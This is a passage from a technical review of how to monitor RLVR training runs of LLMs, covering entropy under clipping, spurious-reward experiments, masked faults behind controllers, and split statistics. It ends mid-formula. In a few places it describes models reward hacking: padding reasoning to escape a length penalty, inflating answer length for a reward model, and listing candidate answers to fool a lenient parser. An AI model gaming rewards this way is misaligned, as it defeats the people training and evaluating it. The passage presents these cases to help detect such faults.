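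*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) restates the more general result behind the formula above, that entropy changes by roughly minus the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The problem is that the formula also assumes each logit changes in proportion to the advantage. Clipping breaks that proportion because it cancels some updates and leaves others.

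Even with informative rewards, the evidence for covariance estimates of entropy change is mixed. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from 11 runs. Its covariance approximation got the direction of the change right in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* looked at changes from one training step to the next and found only weak correlations. It notes that the derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Noise may average out between checkpoints, which would help explain the difference.

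### How clipping moves entropy without a signal

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, add clipping to the calculation. Each bound blocks pushes in one direction only, so negative advantages still act on a token above the upper bound, and positive ones on a token below the lower bound. This splits the entropy change at each position into three parts. For an idealised update known as natural policy gradient, the formula is

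$$\Delta H\approx \eta\,d\,\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb E[A\,S]}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{p\,\mathbb E[A^{-}S\mid \text{low}]}_{\text{clip-low}}-\underbrace{q\,\mathbb E[A^{+}S\mid \text{high}]}_{\text{clip-high}}\Big),\qquad S=-\ln\pi(a)-H$$

Here d measures how often training visits the position, and p and q are the probabilities that the current model picks a token below the lower bound and above the upper bound, respectively. A⁻ and A⁺ are the sizes of negative and positive advantages. S is positive for tokens that are less likely than usual at that position. The reward part is the covariance estimate in another form. It disappears under a random reward, and the two clipping parts remain.

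Suppose random advantages are +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the entropy at some position is 0.20. Since the trainer sampled the batch, the probability of one token there has risen from 0.0100 to 0.0125, a ratio of 1.25, which is above an upper bound of 1.2. Only the token's negative advantages now count, so on average training makes this unlikely token even less likely. The clip-high part is 0.5 × 0.0125 × 4.18, or 0.026, and it lowers entropy. If the probability had fallen to 0.0075 instead, only the positive advantages would count. The clip-low part would be 0.5 × 0.0075 × 4.69, or 0.018, and it would raise entropy.

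The clip-high part is larger in this example because a token whose probability has risen carries more weight than one whose probability has fallen. This may partly explain why clip-high has the larger effect in practice when the two bounds are equal.

The derivation simplifies the model to a tabular softmax policy, a table with a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, so an update in one context never affects another. It also assumes that all responses have the same length and keeps only first-order effects of the learning rate. The formula doesn't by itself show whether each kind of clipping raises or lowers entropy. To prove this, Park and colleagues consider a model one update away from the one that sampled the batch, and assume that a single token holds nearly all the probability at each position.

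That last assumption is demanding. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and the usual bounds of 0.2, it requires the top token to have a probability of at least about 0.987. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, the top token's probability was above 0.99 at 63% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 86% after 360 steps. For Llama3-70B-Instruct, the share was 50%. The proof therefore leaves out the uncertain positions, which contribute most of the average entropy.

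The best evidence about those positions comes from an experiment with a real model and AdamW, the optimiser that such runs typically use. The team copied the complete state of a Qwen2.5-3B run after one update and then made the next update in four ways: without clipping, with clip-low only, with clip-high only and with both. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, using true rewards. On average, clip-low raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 in that update, and clip-high lowered it by about 0.0015. Both directions match the theory, so they don't seem to depend on treating the model as a table.

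### Random-reward runs with different clipping

For their main random-reward experiment, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and gave each rollout a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss. The trainer made 16 updates per batch, which allowed the probability ratios to change. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with true rewards. Each curve averages three runs with different random seeds, and the table shows the direction of each curve.

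| Clipping | Random reward, 1.5B model | True reward, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | Falls | Falls |
| Upper bound removed | Rises | Falls, but less |
| Lower bound removed | Falls further | Falls further |

With the usual bounds, entropy falls whether the reward is true or random. Someone who saw only the entropy curve would probably take it for ordinary RLVR or entropy collapse, and neither would lead them to check the reward.

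Entropy separates the two rewards in this table when the upper bound is removed. But the models differ in size, so the reward may not be the only cause of the difference. Few teams remove the bound, and the previous section showed that entropy can also rise under clip-higher when the reward is sound. A rise in entropy is therefore no better than a fall as a sign of a random reward.

The fall under equal bounds seems to be general. It also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. Changing the random reward didn't remove it, whether the reward was 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7 or was drawn from a normal distribution. Adding a small KL penalty didn't change the directions of the clipping effects.

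Clipping can also make entropy change sharply when nothing is wrong with the reward. Park and colleagues trained the 3B model on true rewards with 15 combinations of clipping bounds. At all three upper bounds they tried, entropy exploded when the lower bound let a token's probability fall by only 10%, but not when it allowed a fall of 15%.

Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards with and without clipping, using 16 rollouts per prompt and a clipping range of 0.2. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The trainer never clipped more than 0.2% of tokens, so clipping can determine whether entropy rises or falls even when it affects very few tokens.

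The rise in entropy without clipping also departs from the covariance estimate, and they explain it with a second-order effect. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.199. A random push that doubles the odds of the more likely token lowers entropy to 0.119, while one that halves them raises it to 0.314. The average of the two is 0.217, so equally likely pushes in opposite directions raise entropy on average. When both tokens have a probability of 0.5, any push lowers entropy. In their two-token analysis, the effect changes sign when the more likely token has a probability of 0.824. They sampled the 7B model's responses to 500 training questions and estimated that 358 of the questions were on the side where the effect raises entropy.

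### Whether a random reward can leave entropy flat

None of these papers shows flat entropy in a pretrained model trained on random rewards. The only run with flat entropy, in Park and colleagues' appendix, used a Qwen2.5-1.5B model with randomly initialised weights. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the data. Such a model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so clipping has no concentrated distribution to act on. Clipping almost never happened with bounds of 0.2, and Park and colleagues had to tighten them to 0.02. The run supports their explanation, but it is unlike the runs a training team would monitor.

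The experiments only imply that a pretrained model's entropy can stay flat under random rewards. Entropy fell with an upper clipping bound of 0.2 and rose with no upper bound, so some setting in between should balance the two parts of clipping, at least for a while. That setting would shift as the model changed, but a controller that adjusts the upper bound, such as ADAPO, could keep finding it as long as it stayed within the controller's range. An adaptive entropy bonus could also hold entropy steady. Steady entropy under clip-higher, as in the *JustRL* run, is therefore not evidence that the reward carries information.

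Only the reward part of the decomposition depends on how rewards relate to tokens. A team could in principle estimate the covariance in that part directly and check whether it is near zero, but none of these papers tests this as a way to detect a corrupted reward. The estimate may also be noisy, because *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that in failed rollouts, the most extreme tokens (nominally the top 1%) accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance.

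### Accuracy gains under random rewards

Held-out accuracy can rise even when the reward is random, so it isn't a reliable fallback if entropy can't identify such a reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised accuracy by about 24 points.

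They attribute the result to GRPO amplifying habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math models often write out a solution in Python-like code without running it, and their answers are more often correct when they do this. Random rewards increased the share of such responses from 65% to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the reported baselines were too low, and that gains in reasoning ability should be measured against the best score the untrained model gets with ordinary prompting. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of Shao and colleagues' paper, subtracts roughly 15 points from each gain to correct for this, which leaves about 5 points for random rewards and 15 for true ones. These estimates are rough, but the concern is reasonable. Chen, Li and colleagues note that Shao and colleagues' prompt omitted the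 usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to such details. A model that starts with an unsuitable prompt can gain accuracy just by settling into a format that works better for it.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), attribute the changes in accuracy under random rewards to the training algorithm. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two simpler methods, but could rise or fall considerably with GRPO and its predecessor PPO. On a toy choice problem with no language model, GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not.

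In reply, Chen, Li and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate and half their batch size, and trained on a different dataset. These differences are a fair reason not to treat the two sets of results as contradictory, though they don't show which set-up is more typical.

Chen, Li and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with the contamination objection, which is that the model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty graders in RLVR, gives the main evidence. Shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards might therefore be helping the model recall answers.

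Chen, Li and colleagues answer that their training problems don't appear among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math, which doesn't help much because the concern is about the test set. Their stronger evidence comes from other models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved when trained on random rewards, both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150 and accuracy collapsed. When the team trained on past AIME problems, this model and QwQ-32B improved steadily in the early epochs, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much. But the paper is inconsistent about whether contamination could also explain the Llama result. Its main text says that the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, while an appendix describes the Llama family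 as uncontaminated.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides better evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more selective data. They trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively.

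In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any usable information about arithmetic. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

### Why random rewards help some models

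Chen, Li and colleagues doubt that clipping causes the accuracy gains. They calculate that under their settings the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from upper clipping. This is limited evidence because it compares only absolute sizes, and a small push that always points the same way can add up to more over many updates than large random pushes that cancel. Their experiments are more convincing, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

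Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. In a group of G rollouts of which n are right, the expected loss of advantage on the right answers is

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, this is 4.0 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But the same expression gives the total advantage that right answers would have received from a true reward. Under random rewards, right answers receive zero advantage on average, whatever n is. So the formula can explain why strong models are disrupted less, but not why they improve. Mao and colleagues add that it can't explain their stored-rollout experiment, in which both checkpoints learned from the same right and wrong answers.

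The results depend on the starting model. *Mirage or Method?* links surprising results of this kind to how often the pretrained model can already solve the task within several attempts. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, partly because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

The experiments also give little support for using low entropy as a substitute for accuracy. In Chen, Li and colleagues' runs on past AIME problems, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but some runs improved and others got worse in both cases.

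### Accuracy as a fallback monitor

A rise in held-out accuracy doesn't show that the reward is sound. In *Spurious Rewards*, a random reward produced almost three-quarters of the gain from a true one, so an alarm triggered only when accuracy stops improving would have missed it. The 7.7-point difference between the two gains depended on having the right reward. A team can't measure that difference without knowing what the same model would have achieved with the true reward.

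The choice of benchmark can reduce the problem. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. But a year of AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Newly generated problems give a larger test set and rule out memorised answers, but Mao and colleagues' results show that random rewards can still produce gains on them. Measuring the starting accuracy with the best available prompt and the same answer format also helps avoid mistaking gains from formatting for learning.

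The most direct reference is a set of short runs of the same model with shuffled rewards. These show how much accuracy the model can gain when the reward carries no information, and only improvement beyond that level is evidence that the real reward works. Several runs are needed because gains can vary widely by chance. In one of Mao and colleagues' settings, 16 runs that differed only in their random draws gained 4.5 points on average, but the best went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

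## Logging the control effort and splitting the averages

Reference runs with shuffled rewards take extra compute. Two other measures need less because they use data the trainer already produces. A team can log the control effort, which changes to offset a masked fault, and it can split each controlled average by group of rollouts or tokens.

### What to log for each control

| Control | Control effort to log | Change to investigate |
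|---|---|---|
| Adaptive entropy coefficient | Its current value, and the share of recent steps at a limit | A lasting departure from healthy runs |
| Clipping, including clip-higher | Shares of tokens hitting clip-low and clip-high at each update, with the current bounds | Any clipping at the first update, or a shift in the balance between the two shares |
| Length penalty | Variance of the task reward, variance of the length term, and their covariance, all within groups | A length term that dominates, or a covariance that turns negative |
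| Length cap and soft punishment | Shares of rollouts truncated and inside the punishment interval | A rise in either share |
| Discarding groups with identical scores | Prompts sampled, groups discarded as all right, and groups discarded as all wrong | A rise in all-wrong groups |

The normal range has to come from healthy runs with the same settings. An alarm can then count consecutive steps outside that range, as the simple entropy alarm does.

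### Flat entropy with a tripled coefficient

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, describe a controller from Tencent that combines proportional and integral control. It multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by 1 + α and the loss on tokens with negative advantages by 1 − α, where

$$\alpha_t=K_p\,(H_t-H^{*})+K_i\sum_{k<t}(H_k-H^{*})$$

When entropy is below the target H*, α turns negative, which gives successful rollouts less weight and raises entropy. At α = −1, the model would learn only from failures. The final version applies these weights only to tokens with a probability above 0.95. The paper's side-by-side plots of entropy and α show entropy settling near its target while α keeps adjusting.

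The default settings are a target of 0.1, K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.01. Suppose α is normally −0.015 in a healthy run, but a data loader gradually narrows the range of problems over 1,000 steps until keeping entropy steady requires an α of −0.045. To supply the extra −0.030, the summed errors must change by about −3, an average shortfall of 0.003 per step. Entropy therefore averages 0.097 instead of 0.100. If readings normally vary by 0.005 from step to step, few people would notice the drop, even though α has tripled.

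The proportional term passes noise in entropy straight into α, so the sum term is worth logging separately. An alarm set at −0.030 on the sum term would go off after roughly 600 steps, which is slow, but an alarm on entropy alone might never have gone off.

A sudden fault would be easier to see with these settings. Entropy could fall to about 0.070 before the proportional term offset the fault's effect, and 100 steps later it would still be about 0.011 below target. Yang and colleagues also prove that without the integral term, an error persists when the trainer reuses a batch for several updates. In that case, entropy itself still shows part of the fault.

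A tripled coefficient can have innocent causes:

- **Ordinary progress.** RLVR tends to lower entropy, so a control may have to push harder later in a run. In the paper's comparison, entropy under plain GRPO dropped sharply after 1,000 steps. Comparing runs at equal training accuracy, as well as at equal steps, helps to rule this out.
- **New data or sampling settings.** Zhang and colleagues show that data and temperature change the starting entropy. A change in either should match an entry in the run's configuration history.
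- **Another control.** New clipping bounds or more updates per batch also change entropy, and the clip shares should move at the same time.
- **More routine text.** If responses gain 1,000 tokens of predictable algebra, average entropy falls although the model decides nothing differently. Total entropy per response would stay about the same.

If none of these fits, a team can measure the downward pressure on entropy directly. As in Park and colleagues' clipping test, the comparison should start from saved training states and use the same fixed text. The team takes one checkpoint from before the coefficient rose and one from after, then trains each for a few steps with the old coefficient. If entropy falls faster from the later checkpoint, the downward pressure has increased. This confirms that the run changed but doesn't identify the cause, so someone still has to inspect the data and read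 rollouts.

### Coefficients at a limit and faults in the control code

A coefficient can also be flat because it has reached a limit. Once the coefficient in Shen's controller reaches its maximum, further faults no longer change it, so an alarm on its rate of change would miss them. Time spent at a limit therefore needs a separate alarm. Entropy becomes informative again at the limit, because the controller can no longer cancel a further fall.

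Reading the statistic and the coefficient together also helps to find faults in the control itself.

| Entropy | Coefficient | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On target | Usual value | No masked push on average entropy, though gaming is possible |
| On target | Far from its usual value | The control is cancelling a push |
| Off target | At its limit | The control has run out of range |
| Off target | Moving, with no response from entropy | The coefficient never reaches the loss |
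| Moving away from target | Moving, and entropy departs faster as it does | The control has the wrong sign |
| Off target | Constant, but not at a limit | The code has stopped updating the coefficient |

The fourth case is easy to miss if the dashboard reads the coefficient from the configuration or the controller, so the code should log the number that actually multiplies the loss term. Restarting from a checkpoint without restoring EntroPIC's summed errors is another risk, because α jumps from −0.045 to about zero and entropy drops until the sum builds up again.

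A control can even corrupt the training objective. The EntroPIC formula, for example, sets no limit on α. With a target of 0.1, an entropy above 1.1 makes the proportional term alone exceed 1. The factor 1 − α then becomes negative, and training starts to reinforce very likely tokens in failed rollouts. An implementation should keep α between −1 and 1 and raise an alarm well before α reaches either limit.

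### Clip shares

For clipping, the control effort is the share of tokens whose updates the trainer cuts off. A token whose probability ratio is above the upper bound still gets its full update if its advantage is negative, so it shouldn't count. The dashboard should show clip-low and clip-high separately because they push entropy in opposite directions.

These shares are small, but a batch contains enough tokens to detect modest changes in them, even though tokens within a response are not independent. A *DAPO* batch of 8,192 rollouts averaging 8,000 tokens contains about 65 million tokens, so a share of 0.2% is about 131,000 tokens. *DAPO* also plots the mean probability of the tokens that hit the upper bound, which is useful because clipping an unlikely token affects entropy more than clipping an average one.

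The shares of tokens clipped depend on how far the weights have moved since sampling. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, and later updates clip more tokens, so an average over all of them changes with the number of updates. Logging the shares separately for each update avoids this. It also helps detect errors, because the trainer should clip nothing at the first update. If the trainer uses probabilities stored by the sampling engine, clipping at the first update means that the engine and the training code assign some tokens probabilities that differ by more than the clipping range allows.

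The rounding fault that Petrenko and colleagues found is the best evidence for logging the share of tokens clipped at each bound. The fault changed how often tokens hit each bound, so these shares would have revealed it even if a controller had held entropy steady. Clip shares are less promising for detecting a corrupted reward, because clipping depends on how far the ratios move, and a wrong reward can move them as far as a right one. In a run with only one update per batch, both shares should be zero, and a nonzero share can reveal only a probability mismatch.

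### How much of the reward comes from length

When a length term P is added to a task reward T, the variance within a group splits into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T+P)=\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(P)+2\operatorname{Cov}(T,P)$$

A simple summary is the length term's share of the total variance, Cov(P, T + P) / Var(T + P). In the earlier *DAPO* group, with six short right answers, one short wrong answer and one right answer of 20,000 tokens, the share is 12%. If the parser rejected all eight answers, the task reward would be constant and the share would be 100%. A rising average share, or a rising number of groups at 100%, suggests that length has started to replace correctness as the training signal. It can also mean that the model now solves most prompts every time, so the all-right and all-wrong groups need separate counts.

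The length term's share of the reward variance may not, on its own, reveal a bug that rewards longer answers. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, and length is unrelated to correctness. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the length term accounts for 14% of the variance. Now suppose a bug adds 0.0001 per token to the task reward, which cancels the penalty.

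| | Healthy | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of task reward | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Variance of length term | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Covariance | 0 | −0.04 |
| Total variance | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Length term's share | 14% | 0% |

The share falls to zero and the penalty seems to have stopped mattering, even though it is exactly cancelling the bug. The covariance reveals the cancellation, so the dashboard should show all three parts. A penalty that multiplies the task reward doesn't separate this way, and comparing advantages with and without the length factor is a better measure in that case.

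### Truncated rollouts

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calls high truncation rates "a reliable warning signal of instability" and recommends monitoring them closely. In one extended GRPO run, instability coincided with a rising truncation rate. The paper adds that larger models and higher token limits substantially reduce the risk, so the same rate may be harmless in another run.

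Two other papers suggest that a universal threshold for truncation is unwise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports stable training with truncation rates as high as 20%. Its trainer gives a truncated rollout an estimated value instead of a zero, so it doesn't treat an unfinished answer as a wrong one. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) deliberately capped a small reasoning model's rollouts at between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. More than 45% of rollouts were truncated at first, and more than 10% still were after 200 steps. An alarm fixed at 10% would have sounded throughout that period. It is more sensible to trigger the alarm when truncation rises above the run's own recent level, judged against earlier runs with the same cap.

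The share of responses inside the punishment interval should have its own curve. If it rises while the truncation rate stays flat, the penalty is probably stopping long responses before they reach the cap. If both rise, the penalty is becoming less effective at limiting the longest responses.

### Discarded prompts

*DAPO* keeps sampling until it has 512 prompts with both correct and incorrect answers, so a fault that removes prompts from the batch also raises the number it has to sample. Suppose the answers are normally all correct for 20% of prompts and all wrong for 16%. The trainer then samples about 800 prompts per batch. Then a parser starts rejecting every answer to one type of problem, which makes up 10% of the data.

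| Per batch | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sampled | 800 | 889 |
| Discarded as all right | 160 | 160 |
| Discarded as all wrong | 128 | 217 |
| Kept | 512 | 512 |

The all-wrong count normally varies by about 13 from batch to batch, so an increase of 89 is clear in a single batch. If the rejected problems otherwise resemble the rest, length and entropy in the kept batch stay the same. The counts also need to be broken down by data source, because a 10% loss spread over the whole dataset is harder to trace than the loss of every prompt from one source.

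A growing all-right count is normal, and *DAPO* reports that it keeps rising during training. A growing all-wrong count is less expected unless someone has added harder problems. Another advantage of these counts is that an entropy bonus may hardly affect them. In *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, Gu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a uniform bonus clearly raised entropy but left the shares of all-right and all-wrong prompts close to those in the run without it.

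### Splitting response length

Opposite changes in two groups can cancel in an average. In this constructed example, accuracy improves, right answers get shorter and wrong answers get longer:

| | Early in the run | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50%, averaging 5,000 tokens | 60%, averaging 4,000 tokens |
| Wrong answers | 50%, averaging 7,000 tokens | 40%, averaging 9,000 tokens |
| All answers | 6,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |

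The overall mean length depends on the shares of right and wrong answers as well as the length of each. A change in accuracy alone would have lowered the mean to 5,800 tokens, with no change in how the model answers. In a batch of 8,192 rollouts, a change of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens in either group's mean length should be obvious. Such a change might mean that the model has stopped checking its right answers and repeats itself when it is stuck. Reading a few samples from each group would show whether this is so.

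The split into right and wrong answers depends on the grader, so a grading fault puts some rollouts in the wrong group. Difficulty bands avoid this if the team sets them before training, using a grader it has checked to measure the starting model's success rate on each prompt. Bands based on current accuracy would shift as the model learned, and would put prompts whose answers are parsed wrongly among the hardest. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, truncation lowered accuracy only slightly on average but did disproportionate harm on harder tasks such as AIME, which is a reason to separate difficulty levels.

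Quantiles reveal changes that affect only some rollouts. Suppose a formatting bug makes 6% of responses stop after 20 tokens. The mean falls only from 6,000 to about 5,640, but the 5th percentile falls to 20. High quantiles track growth in the upper tail until they reach the length cap, and beyond that point the share of truncated responses tracks it. Only about 80 rollouts in a *DAPO* batch lie above the 99th percentile, often from a handful of prompts, so the 95th percentile is less noisy.

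Splitting the averages between reasoning and final answer has the best direct evidence. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to pretrained models without first fine-tuning them on worked examples. They trained on mathematics and science problems with checkable answers, plus open-ended requests that a reward model scored from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the open-ended requests grew rapidly longer, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Zeng, Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher.

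Average total length rose in that run, which can also be a good sign, as length and AIME accuracy rose together in the team's main runs. Someone looking only at total length could have mistaken longer answers for deeper reasoning, but the split shows that only the answers had grown. This is one comparison on one model, with a reward model scoring responses instead of a program. It supports logging reasoning and answer lengths separately in any run that marks where reasoning ends, but it doesn't show how often the split would reveal a fault in ordinary RLVR.

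### Splitting entropy

A team can track entropy at likely decision points separately from the average. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, give each position a score that picks out such points. They keep only the most likely tokens at the position, rescale their probabilities and compute

$$s=\frac{H'}{\ln n}+\beta\,\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

where H′ is the entropy over the n remaining tokens, p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. An even choice between two tokens scores 1 + β, and a choice of 0.9 against 0.1 scores 0.47 + 0.2β. The method then averages entropy mainly over high-scoring positions.

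In the earlier response with 20 even choices between methods, losing those choices lowered average entropy by less than 1%. If the average covers only the 80 most uncertain positions, and the 60 that aren't choices between methods have an entropy of 0.40, it starts at 0.47. When the 20 choices disappear, the next most uncertain positions replace them. If those also have an entropy of about 0.40, the average falls to 0.40, a 15% drop that is much easier to detect. Counting the positions where the second most likely token has at least half the probability of the most likely one would give a clearer signal still, because the count could fall to zero.

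*PAEC* tests the score as a training method rather than as a monitor. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average majority-vote result over five mathematics benchmarks from 35.5 with GRPO to 41.6. Its average accuracy on single answers was 32.7, against 32.4 for the adaptive method of Zhang and colleagues. *PAEC* also describes the score as only a proxy that does not identify tokens that cause later success. A choice between two synonyms would score as highly as a choice of method.

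Entropy can also be split by outcome. Gu and colleagues started from a simpler scheme, with advantages of +1 for successful rollouts and −1 for failed ones, and applied GRPO's weights, which depend on the group's accuracy, to only one of the two groups at a time. Weighting successful rollouts raised entropy and weighting failed ones lowered it, but test accuracy improved in both cases. A uniform entropy bonus also raised entropy, but gave lower accuracy than weighting successful rollouts.

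The same rise or fall in average entropy can therefore have different effects on accuracy. The paper calls the entropy gained through successes "productive" and the entropy removed through failures "noisy", but its main evidence comes from total entropy in each run. The result is a reason to log entropy separately for right and wrong rollouts, though the experiments don't establish what gap between the two is healthy.

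The paper also tracks a more useful statistic for catching corruption, the average change in log-probability of correct rollouts after each update. A bug-free update should generally make right answers more likely relative to wrong ones. If a bug flips the advantages after grading, right answers become less likely relative to wrong ones. If a bug attaches scores to the wrong rollouts, the difference between the changes for right and wrong answers averages about zero, provided the log keeps the original grades. The size of the change depends on the training recipe, because right and wrong answers often share long opening passages, and penalising a wrong answer can also make a right one less likely. The check can't reliably detect a faulty grader, because it relies on the grader to identify the correct rollouts.

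For agents that use tools, Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) recommends computing statistics separately before and after tool calls during training. Its method tracks the 95th percentile, across tokens, of the absolute log ratio between the current model's probability and a reference model's. In a small reproduction, this percentile grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts, while loss, reward, entropy and overall KL divergence remained stable.

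This barely shows in the totals because it can involve so few tokens. If 5% of tokens follow a tool call, the top 5% of those are only 0.25% of all tokens. Microsoft also tracks effective sample size, which measures how evenly weight is spread over tokens and is usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². For example, 99 tokens with weight 1 and one with weight 10 give an effective sample size of about 60. Microsoft treats this measure as supporting evidence because its value depends on the window and the batch.

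Its experiments were short and small, and they concern unstable updates rather than a corrupted reward. The post reports no entropy figures for the two contexts, but the same code could compute them. Splitting the averages at tool calls might also expose a faulty loss mask, because retrieved text appears only after a call.

### Controls that act on the groups

A split loses its value when training controls the groups separately. Zhang and colleagues' controller, which reserves its entropy bonus for hard prompts, can keep entropy up in the hardest band while entropy in the easier bands is free to change. Logging the average coefficient for each band restores some of the lost information. Adaptive Length Penalty has a similar effect on length. Its penalty per token is nine times as large on a prompt with 90% accuracy as on one with 10%, so the same fault may show up mainly on hard prompts.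 *PAEC* applies both a bonus and a floor to its average over decision points, so that average is controlled too.

Zeng and colleagues' length penalty depends on how much longer the answer is than the reasoning. It starts at a difference of 512 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,048. With an answer of 3,000 tokens and reasoning of 1,000, the penalty is 0.97, and the trainer doubles it before subtracting it from the reward. Adding 1,500 tokens of padding to the reasoning removes this penalty. A separate penalty on the answer's length remains, but it doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is useful.

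In the team's mixed training, reasoning and answer lengths both grew gradually under these penalties. When the team trained only on open-ended requests with the same penalties, both lengths grew sharply after about 50 steps, and they stopped the run at around 150 because of reward hacking. An alarm on the gap between the two lengths could have missed this growth, which was visible in either raw length. A team that penalises such a gap should keep both raw lengths on the dashboard and also split the averages by a property that no control uses, such as the problem's topic or source.

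Each added split also creates another chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent curves each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the chance of at least one on a given day is 18%. Stricter thresholds for individual groups reduce this chance but slow detection. Alternatively, the people monitoring the run can review a group's rollouts when that group alone looks unusual, and stop the run only if they see a second sign.

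## Adding statistics that the training objective does not touch

Even when a reviewer splits average length and entropy by group, controls can act on both within each group. A typical RLVR run also produces statistics that no term in the reward or the loss depends on. But once a team selects checkpoints, drops rollouts or adds a penalty because of one of these statistics, it has started to control that statistic too.

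### Held-out accuracy

The held-out gap is accuracy on training prompts minus accuracy on prompts the model never trains on. Plotting the two together is worthwhile because *DAPO* found that final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy. Rewards first have to be converted to accuracy. *DAPO* scores answers +1 or −1, so a mean reward of 0.4 corresponds to 70% accuracy. A team should also compute training accuracy before discarding any prompts and without the length penalty. The held-out prompts should come from the same sources as the training prompts, and answers to both should be sampled with the same settings. At an accuracy near 60%, one answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

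A widening gap between training and held-out accuracy suggests that the model has memorised training answers or found an exploit that works only on the training problems. A grading fault that affects both sets equally leaves the gap unchanged. For example, if a parser accepts any response that contains the right number, the model can learn to list many candidates, and both accuracies rise. Grading the held-out answers with a second, independently written grader would expose this.

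The gap between training and validation reward can also narrow while a run fails. In one run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the gap shrank from 0.281 to 0.188 as training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The dashboard should therefore show both curves as well as the difference. Rising held-out accuracy does not prove that the reward is sound, since random rewards can raise it too.

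Held-out accuracy becomes a target when a team uses it to guide training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a long run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, describes a validation set made from parts of five evaluation benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. When validation scores dropped sharply or stopped improving, the team reset parts of the training state and often changed other settings. This is sensible, but it favours choices that raise those scores. A separate test set that plays no part in these decisions would give a less biased measure of accuracy.

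### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the unbiased estimate is

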